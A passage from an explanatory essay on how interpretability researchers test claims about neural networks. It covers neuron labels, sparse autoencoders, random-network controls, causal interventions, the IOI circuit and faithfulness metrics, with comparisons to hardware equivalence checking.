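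On average, the neurons did not activate on about a third of the examples that GPT-4's labels covered (precision 0.64), and the labels missed half of the examples that did activate the neurons (recall 0.50). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Labels assigned to neurons at random scored 0, so GPT-4's labels contained some information about the neurons.

One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. It also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia.

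Huang and colleagues explain how such labels can get high scores. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "2000 and 2001". If half of the label's test examples contain "2001", its precision is 0.50. OpenAI's score used five top examples and five random ones, so it would detect the error only if a random example contained "2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of detecting the error is about 0.5%.

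They also tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its value with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran these tests on groups of neurons with similar labels, using tasks such as converting units and naming capitals.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. The exception was neurons with labels about numbers. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, so choosing by label had missed useful neurons in those layers. But the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

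Some labels are also too vague to test. The label "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain "related to". In hardware, an equivalence check can't start until someone has written down the exact function. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing explanations, though non-specialists would find the labels harder to read.

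### Sanity checks for the scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the methods used to score labels. They damaged correct labels in two ways. One test made a label too narrow by removing half of the inputs it covered. The other made it too broad by adding random inputs until it covered twice as many. A sound score should fall in both cases.

The researchers ran these tests on image and language models in eight settings. They also measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons with a known function, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. A perfect ranking gets 1 on this measure, and random guessing gets about 0.

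| Score | Fell when label was too narrow | Fell when label was too broad | Ranking of known labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% of neurons | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |

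Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, F1, cosine similarity, intersection over union (the overlap between the label and the neuron's activity) and AUPRC (which summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs). Correlation passed on a representative sample but failed on the top-and-random sample that OpenAI used.

The failures occur mainly because many neurons are rarely active. In the dog example, the label "animals" has a balanced accuracy of 0.985, compared with 1 for the correct label, and this gap shrinks as the neuron is active less often. But its F1 score is only 0.40.

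Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement. The tests don't establish that a passing score is reliable in every case, and they depend on somebody knowing which inputs a label covers. In practice, another language model often makes this judgement.

### What else can raise a score

Labelling has become much cheaper since 2023. EleutherAI, a research organisation, estimated that its open-source system could label 1.5 million features in GPT-2 for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Such systems often test labels in two simpler ways. In "detection", a model reads a label and decides which texts activate the feature. In "fuzzing", the model sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label.

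Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a simple rule can do well on fuzzing without a label. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stores 17-token excerpts cut around each feature's strongest activity. In 91.3% of the activating examples, the peak is on the ninth token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

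The website hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks in the inactive examples were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. A separate rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

Chen found a similar problem in OpenAI's original test data, which list the most strongly activating texts first. A rule that predicted activity on the first five texts gave a correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, so the exact margin matters less than the fact that such a simple rule could compete.

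The language models may not have used these shortcuts. In the few cases where the position of the mark indicated the wrong answer, they rarely chose it. The labels also helped, though the original fuzzing scores couldn't measure how much. When Chen cut ordinary text at random positions, one scoring model achieved a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined whether scores stay the same when researchers repeat the process. They measured the share of variation that comes from stable differences between features, where 0.75 or more counts as good. When they drew different examples from the same collection of text, this value was about zero for simulation scores in both models they tested. For detection, it was 0.18 and 0.07. The ten best features in one draw often overlapped with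 the ten best in another no more than chance would predict.

Rewording the labels made much less difference to simulation and detection scores, so much of the instability came from the choice of examples. A score for a neuron's label depends on the examples used, whereas a hardware equivalence check would return the same proof or counterexample whatever inputs an analyst had tried before.

Some systems now choose new inputs instead of relying on a fixed set. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes a label, tests it and revises it. This process resembles the hardware programs that use counterexamples to improve a guess, but in hardware a solver can also prove that no counterexamples remain.

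### One neuron, several features

If a network uses superposition, a neuron may have no short label that fits it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies superposition in small networks, including one that represents five features in two dimensions.

A simpler version has three features, f₁, f₂ and f₃, and two internal numbers, x and y. The network can represent the features as three directions, 120° apart:

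x = f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃

y = (√3/2)f₂ − (√3/2)f₃

If only f₁ is present, with a value of 1, then x is 1 and y is 0. The network can read each feature back by computing how far the point (x, y) lies along that feature's direction. This gives 1 for f₁ and −½ for each of the others. ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so all three readings are correct.

If f₁ and f₂ are both 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the right features are active in the output, but at half their true values. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once.

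The label "feature 1" for x is only partly right, because x also changes with f₂ and f₃. This overlap conflicts with the rule in Subramanyan and colleagues' selection program that each gate can belong to at most one reported module. Under that rule, at least one of the three features would be left without a number, because there are only two to assign.

The hardware rule is also a convenience, since a gate can belong to an adder inside a multiplier. But these nested labels describe the same calculation at different scales, while features in superposition can be unrelated. Chips also reuse parts for different tasks. Maggie reused its four arithmetic units this way, but its control signals determined which operation ran at each step. In superposition, several features can contribute to the same number at once, with no separate signal to show which ones are present.

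However, a neuron with several meanings doesn't prove that a network uses superposition, which concerns how a whole layer represents its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that such neurons can also occur in random networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to recover the individual features. It takes a layer's activity x, now a long list of numbers, and converts it into a much longer list z, in which most values are zero. It then uses z to reconstruct x:

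z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts the weights W, the offsets b and the directions d. A common training objective penalises the reconstruction error and the sum of the values in z. Researchers then label each position in z as they would a neuron. In the three-feature example, an ideal SAE would have three positions in z, one for each direction.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Each SAE had 73,728 positions, 32 times the number of values in the layer.

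They also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each example combined about 20 of them. When all features were equally common, one type of SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types recovered almost none (one found only 3), even though their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variation in the data.

In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation. The best recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, mostly the common ones. Heap and colleagues had near-perfect recovery on easier artificial data, so SAEs can work under favourable conditions.

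This failure is possible because different sets of features can reconstruct the same activity. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on a Stanford website, argues that the features aren't uniquely determined even with perfect reconstruction and fixed sparsity. Similarly, two netlists with the same function can have different modules. But a chip analyst can at least inspect the physical gates, while the positions in z are part of the SAE, not the original network.

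*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes other known problems, including duplicate features, features that split or absorb one another, and features that change when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed.

### Controls with random networks

If labels describe what a network has learned, they should score worse on a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of language models. They trained SAEs on ordinary models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a Llama model label them and test the labels.

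In many cases, especially in the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. In another control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random representation, so even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common. Scores then fell to near chance, so the random networks hadn't matched the trained ones just because the test accepted any label.

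One likely explanation is that a random network still represents the same token consistently. An SAE can therefore find a feature that responds only to "file", and the label "the word 'file'" would be correct and easy to test. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, but in the random models the activity stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens.

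A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* makes the same objection to a broad reading of the result. The commenter found three random-network features among the paper's samples, and all three responded to single tokens. The commenter also reports that several interpretability researchers considered the results valid but thought the labelling system partly explained them.

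Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim only that a high average score can't establish that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing. They also note that earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference between trained and random networks.

In hardware, someone could connect gates at random and still find an exact formula for the output, but the formula wouldn't show that anybody had designed the gates to perform that function. Similarly, the random-network result means that a label such as "the word 'file'" can still accurately describe a feature's activity, but we can't infer from the label that training created the feature.

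*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found high detection scores on a random version of GPT-2 too, but the features didn't reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE with different random seeds. The paper therefore proposes supplementing the label score with a check on whether features recur.

As a different control, Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but restricted what the SAE could learn. In the mildest version, each direction d had to stay close to its random starting point. These SAEs' labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for unrestricted ones, and the restricted SAEs also did about as well in tests that edited facts in the model.

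"Close" still allowed each direction to turn by up to 37°, which is a lot of freedom in thousands of dimensions. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the SAEs explained 58% of the variation instead of 85%, and their editing scores fell from at least 0.72 to between 0.57 and 0.62. The stricter control therefore showed a benefit from training. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

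### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Even a perfect description of what activates a feature leaves out the feature's effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It would get the same label whether it makes the model capitalize the next word or helps the model count sentences.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared labels based on what activates a feature with labels based on how the feature affects the model's output. They tested neurons and SAE features from four language models. For the input-based labels, a model read the texts that activated the feature most strongly. For the output-based labels, the researchers used two methods. One calculates from the weights which tokens the feature directly promotes or suppresses. The other increases the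 feature's activity and records which tokens' logits change most.

One feature was active mainly in texts about business and competition, but increasing it made the model write about war. Either observation alone would have led to a broader label, but together they suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The researchers tested each label on both sides:

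- **Input:** A language model wrote five sentences that fit the label and five neutral ones. The label passed if the feature was more active on average in the sentences that fit.
- **Output:** The researchers increased the feature and two randomly chosen features, and collected the text that the model wrote in each case. The label passed if another model could use it to pick out the right set of texts. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

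Input-side labels usually did better on the input test, and output-side labels on the output test. The gap varied, reaching 15 to 30 percentage points at its largest. Combining the two kinds of label generally gave the best results on both tests. For Gemma-2, the combined labels beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points.

The input test is lenient, since the label "animals" would probably pass even if the neuron responds only to dogs. The output test increases a feature far beyond what a particular text might require, so a label that describes this effect may not describe the feature's usual contribution.

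The adder inside c2670's comparator shows the same distinction in hardware. "Adder" describes how the part turns its inputs into outputs, and "comparator" describes what the chip uses the result for. An input-side label on a feature describes only how text activates the feature. Labeling the feature's effect on the model's prediction requires an output test.

Some SAE features appear "dead" because no text in the sample activates them. Output-side labels can also help researchers find texts that do, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed for some of these features in Gemma-2.

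## Testing claims about groups of components

A label on one feature doesn't explain how that feature works with the rest of the network. Researchers who study network circuits make the larger claim that a group of components carries out the steps of an algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as dividing a system into parts, describing the parts and testing the descriptions. When a test fails, the description or the division may be wrong, just as one stray inverter can keep an adder from matching its reference. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that "mechanistic" in its narrow sense requires causal evidence, so most of these tests are interventions.

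### Removing a value or replacing it

Suppose a component outputs 11 on one input and 9 on another, and a later component subtracts 10 to get 1 or −1. A researcher who runs the first input can replace the 11 in several ways:

| Replacement | Value | Result after subtracting 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 |
| Average of the two inputs | 10 | 0 |
| Value from the other input | 9 | −1 |

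Setting the value to zero makes the later component produce −10, which it never does in normal use, so the resulting damage may show only that the later component needs a number near 10. Replacing the value with its average keeps the constant part and removes whatever differs between the inputs. Patching replaces the value with the one from the opposite input, so if the model's answer reverses, the component carried information that decides between these two inputs. None of these replacements shows how the network calculated the 11.

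### Swapping values in (a + b) + c

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher claims that one component stores a + b and a later component adds c to it. The researcher can test this with an interchange intervention, which means running the network on a second input, copying the component's value into a run on the first input, and checking whether the output changes as it would if the component stored a + b. Comparing outputs can't test the claim, because (a + b) + c and (a + c) + b are equal for all numbers.

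Let the first input be 1, 2, 3, with the output 6, and the second be 4, 7, 2. If the component stores a + b, the swap brings in 11, and the network should output 11 + 3 = 14. Other possibilities predict other outputs:

| What the component stores | Value copied in | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 11 | 14 |
| a + c | 6 | 8 |
| b + c | 9 | 10 |
| a only | 4 | 9 |
| Nothing that the network uses | any | 6 |

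The choice of inputs matters as much as it does in hardware. With 4, 5, 6 as the second input, the first three rows would all predict 12, so the swap couldn't distinguish them. Researchers usually report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. The test is based on the theory of causal abstraction, under which an algorithm is a simplified account of a network if interventions on one have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the other.

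Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, tests a hypothesis with swaps that should not change the output if the hypothesis is correct. Suppose a network adds a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that one component stores a + b. Replacing that component's value for the input 1, 2, 3 with its value for 0, 3, 9 should leave the output at 6, because a + b is 3 for both inputs. If the component stores only a, the output falls to 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, all inputs count as equivalent for it, so researchers can replace its value with one from any input.

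*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) discusses how these tests can miss a wrong label. Suppose a component is labeled as storing a positive number x but actually stores 1/x, and later components convert it back. If a researcher copies in the stored value for x = 4, which is ¼, the later components recover 4 and the output matches the prediction. Neither causal scrubbing nor interchange-intervention accuracy can expose the mistake. Comparing the stored value with x exposes it if the researcher may convert between them only with a straight-line formula, because the line that converts 1 to 1 and ½ to 2 converts ¼ to 2.5 instead of 4.

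### How GPT-2 picks the right name

The best-known network circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A simple algorithm solves it by finding the names, dropping any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains.

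Wang and colleagues measured success by subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. The two figures probably don't conflict, because "Mary" can score higher than "John" while some other word scores higher than both, and the model gave the correct name an average probability of 49%.

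The researchers started at the output and worked backwards with path patching, which replaces a head's output only where it feeds chosen later components. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names, so the grammar stayed the same but no name was repeated. They arrived at 26 attention heads in seven classes:

| Class | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about a name to the next token |
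| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Signal the same repetition, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Supply the name if the name movers are missing |

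The evidence is strongest for the name movers. They gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. The researchers also calculated from the weights what each of these heads would output if it attended fully to a name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

A further experiment refined the label "duplicate token head" by testing whether these heads and the induction heads pass on which name was repeated or where it first appeared. Patching in a different position caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while patching in a different name at the same position caused less than 8%. The heads therefore pass on a position. Wang and colleagues say they lacked time for some further checks on both classes.

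One of the two negative name movers is L10H7, the head that McDougall and colleagues later described as suppressing copies of any predicted word. Wang and colleagues studied it mainly in sentences about names, and speculated that it hedges against confident mistakes. Their early results also suggested that some heads work against the model's prediction in other tasks. The label "negative name mover" was accurate for sentences about names but too narrow for the head.

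### When other heads take over

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to supply the name, and the researchers labelled the eight most influential ones "backup name movers".

Before the removal, four of these eight heads closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two favoured "John". The researchers suggest that the model learned to compensate because its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, but they didn't test this.

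Such self-repair makes ablation hard to interpret. If either of two parts can produce an answer alone, removing one has no effect, and a researcher who tests each separately will conclude that neither matters. Similarly, removing any one of GPT-2's MLP layers except the first left the model able to do the task well, but removing all the later ones together made it fail. Ablating these parts one at a time therefore understates what they do. The lesions of the 6502 processor misled in a different way, by making general-purpose transistors look specific to one game.

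The opposite mistake is also possible. A head that supplies the name after three others are removed may hardly do so in the undamaged model, so "name mover" would be the wrong label for its normal role.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the whole group against three criteria. In each test, they replaced the output of each head outside the network circuit with that head's average output over the sentences with unrelated names.

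The network circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model. Its logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. A smaller version without the backup and negative heads was off by only 0.1, so it scored as more faithful even though it left out ten heads with a demonstrable effect.

The completeness test is meant to catch such omissions. The researchers remove the same heads from the network circuit and the full model, and the two should still perform alike. If the model has two interchangeable copies of a mechanism and the network circuit includes only one, removing that copy breaks the network circuit but not the model.

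There were too many subsets of the 26 heads to test them all, so the researchers sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps. A search that picked heads one by one to make the gap as large as possible reached 3.09, nearly the full logit difference. The smaller version did about as badly in this search, though the simpler samples had already shown that it was incomplete. Searching for the worst case is closer to what a hardware solver does, and it led to a different verdict from random testing.

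Minimality means that every head matters in at least one condition. For each head, the researchers looked for other heads they could remove first so that removing this one would change the result. Every head passed, although removing some of them changed the result by only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model rated John more likely than Mary in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary",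 which their analysis doesn't cover.

### How the test affects the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind a faithfulness score:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths
- what value to put in
- whether to do this at every token or only at some
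- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to change the network circuit or everything outside it

A comparison of seven well-known studies found that no two made all six choices the same way. The IOI study specified its network circuit by connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. This leaves every connection between two included heads working, even one that the proposed circuit doesn't contain.

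The direction of the test can also affect the result. If researchers put corrupted values on every connection outside the network circuit, information about the original sentence can reach the output only through it. If they start from a corrupted sentence and restore the components inside the circuit, the restored information can also travel along connections outside it.

Miller and colleagues found that scores for IOI and other network circuits were highly sensitive to such choices. They conclude that a score partly reflects the researchers' method, and that the choice of ablation changes which task the network circuit has to perform. The 87% for IOI therefore holds for one method, which replaces the outputs of whole heads with averages from matching sentence templates. Tests on complete paths are the strictest, but researchers often can't run them because the number of paths grows exponentially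 with the number of layers.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** The network circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence:** Once researchers remove the network circuit, the rest of the model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
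- **Minimality:** Removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added for comparison.

They applied these to two network circuits from Tracr, whose function is known, and to four that researchers had found in trained transformers:

| Network circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built with Tracr | Passed | Passed | Passed |
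| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring (completing code documentation) | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| IOI | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Failed | Failed | Failed |

"Equivalence" is much weaker here than in hardware. The test counts only how often the network circuit and the full network outperform each other, so a circuit that was far better on half the inputs and far worse on the rest would pass. A pass also means only that the data didn't reveal a problem, and a small sample is less likely to reveal one, so failures are more informative than passes. Even so, Shi and colleagues found that the four network circuits were far from random selections, and that two of them could lose 20% of their connections with little effect.

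The IOI circuit passed a minimality test in Wang and colleagues' original study but failed a different one in Shi and colleagues' study. Shi and colleagues remove one connection and leave everything else in place. If two parts can replace each other, removing a connection in either changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues' test could remove one part first and then show that the other mattered. The circuit's eight backup heads may explain some of the disagreement.

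Because the IOI result is famous, an AI agent that rediscovers its heads may only be remembering them, just as the language models in the tests of LOCA may have remembered the public serial controller. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit from memory. GPT-5 gives the main classes of heads and some head numbers, but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

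### Checking steps separately and together

Wang and colleagues mostly tested their network circuit by its effect on the output. Palumbo and colleagues want evidence about every intermediate step as well. They draw on program analysis, where researchers study a simplified version of a program, and they require two translations. One converts the network's activity into the variables of the proposed algorithm, and the other converts those variables back into activity. With these, a researcher can check four conditions, or axioms, at each step:

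| Axiom | What the researcher does | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Runs the algorithm from the start up to this step | The network's translated value at this step |
| Component equivalence | Runs only this step of the algorithm, on the network's translated value from the step before | The network's translated value at this step |
| Prefix replaceability | Replaces everything in the network up to this step with the algorithm | The network's final output |
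| Component replaceability | Replaces only this step | The network's final output |

The conditions don't have to hold on every input. Each has an error rate, which the researchers estimate from a sample.

Their main case study is a small transformer that they trained on 2-SAT. In this problem, the input is a formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)", and the question is whether any choice of true and false values satisfies all its clauses. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network was 99.76% accurate. They proposed that it works in three steps:

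1. The first layer reads the formula as a list of clauses.
2. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula against particular choices of values. Five variables allow 32 choices.
3. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

These are the error rates, as upper limits with 95% confidence:

| Axiom | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.28% |
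| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 1.28% |
| Component replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 0.43% |

The 0.004% means the researchers found no mismatch in 80,000 test formulas. The 18.2% is less alarming than it looks, because a formula counts as an error if the description is wrong about any of the 34 neurons. Most of these errors didn't change the final answer.

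The researchers also tried a simpler description, in which each neuron responds to one or more choices of values and nothing suppresses it. This raised the internal error at step 2 from 18.2% to 30.9%. But when they put the simpler description into the network, the final answer changed in 0.29% of cases, compared with 1.28% for the earlier description. Someone who tested only outputs would therefore have preferred the simpler description, even though it describes the neurons less accurately.

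Part of this success also came from how the researchers translated the algorithm's values back into activity. They counted a neuron as active above 0.5 but set active neurons to 2 in the translation. Without this boost, the replacement changed 24.9% of answers with the more detailed description and 13.5% with the simpler one.

To show why the prefix conditions matter, they damaged step 1 of the algorithm so that it replaced each clause with a random one 1% of the time. About 9.6% of ten-clause formulas then contained a replaced clause. At step 3, the component equivalence error stayed at 0.43%, because that test still used values from the real network. The prefix equivalence error rose from 1.28% to 3.15%, because the damaged clauses carried through to the end of the calculation.

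Palumbo and colleagues show that if every step has a component-equivalence error of at most ε, the prefix error after i steps can be as large as iε. Ten steps with 1% error each could together be wrong 10% of the time, and with a hundred such steps the bound reaches 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

RTLREX's proof for test22 was done in parts. Checking the parts separately was enough to prove the whole because each part held for every input, so there were no errors to accumulate. A neural network researcher who tests each step on only a sample of inputs also has to test the steps together, because small errors in the steps could accumulate.

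Applying the axioms also shows what a description leaves out. Palumbo and colleagues outline how to apply them to IOI but don't carry out a full test. Wang and colleagues hadn't specified how the model combines the outputs of heads with the same function, or exactly what the S-inhibition heads write. A researcher would have to settle both before starting the comparison.

### Many explanations for one small network

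When a description passes its tests, other descriptions may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They then let a neuron in one of these parts be labeled as a logic gate if its activity was consistent with that gate. The 85 parts had 45,543 consistent sets of labels in total, an average of 535.8 each.

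One reason is that a neuron's activity isn't limited to 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron adds two input bits, a and b, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It's an OR gate if the researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "on", but an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. Later neurons may rule out one reading, but in these networks many combinations of readings survived. A chip analyst can't choose the cut-off, because the chip's design determines which voltages count as 0 and 1.

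The researchers then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Perfect accuracy on this causal test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because a wrong algorithm can also achieve it.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid network circuits.

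Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very unlike language models. They also consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets people predict or control a model. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but predict the same motions. But Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough for anyone who wants to know which steps the network takes, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different account.

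Hardware descriptions aren't unique either, but the proof can settle them because they are claims about the output function. Matching outputs can't show that a network uses one algorithm rather than another, because that claim is about the network's internal steps.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

Many researchers allow a variable of the algorithm to be spread over many neurons. They convert a layer's activity into separate variables and back with an alignment map, which they train to make interchange interventions succeed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if this map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm fits almost any network.

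The proof assumes that the network solves the task and has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that each layer's activity is different for every input, and that some activity in each layer leads to each possible output. The adder shows why the result is plausible. If a layer's activity identifies the input, a sufficiently flexible map can work out a, b and c from it and calculate a + b itself. After a swap, the map can produce an activity that makes the network output the predicted sum, even if the network doesn't store a + b anywhere.

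One test of this used the IOI task on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. A flexible map matched it perfectly to models with random weights, which can't do the task. In another experiment, the map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. It had evidently learned those training names instead of finding a general variable in the model.

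Chip analysts also search for mappings, but theirs can only reorder wires, invert them and hold side inputs at fixed values. An 8-bit adder's 16 input wires have about 21 trillion possible orders, but no reordering can add two numbers, so the gates must do the addition. Even these limited mappings can make a label ambiguous, because inverting all of an AND gate's inputs and its output makes it an OR gate.

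The match with two quantifiers guards against the same trick by requiring one setting of the side inputs to work for all the data. A flexible alignment map doesn't have this restriction, so it can respond to each input separately. This comparison doesn't appear in either field's literature.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate a layer's activity but not calculate new functions of it. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this encouraging but can't justify it formally. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

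Interpretability researchers had a similar argument about probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activity. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that, in badly designed experiments, many probes seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers responded by adding baselines, penalising complicated probes or allowing only simple geometric ones. Sutter and colleagues think these responses never settled the argument, and advise choosing restrictions case by case and testing maps on new inputs.

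Linear maps miss any variable that a network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of such a variable in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have them. If a search with linear maps fails to find an algorithm in a language model, that is therefore reasonable evidence that the model doesn't implement it, but not proof.

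## Rival explanations of networks that do arithmetic

Interpretability researchers who study small networks trained on one arithmetic task work in conditions close to a chip analyst's. They choose the function and can run the network on every possible input, so they can check directly whether it adds. They have still disagreed about how it adds, and some have tried to test the competing explanations by proof.

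### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs, and much later in training it also got nearly all the others right.

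Nanda and colleagues claim that the network adds by rotating around a circle. A clock face, where numbers wrap around at 12, gives a small example. Each number has an angle, 30° further round than the number before, and the network stores the angle's cosine and sine. For 9, the angle A is 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. For 5, the angle B is 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. Two identities give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

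cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

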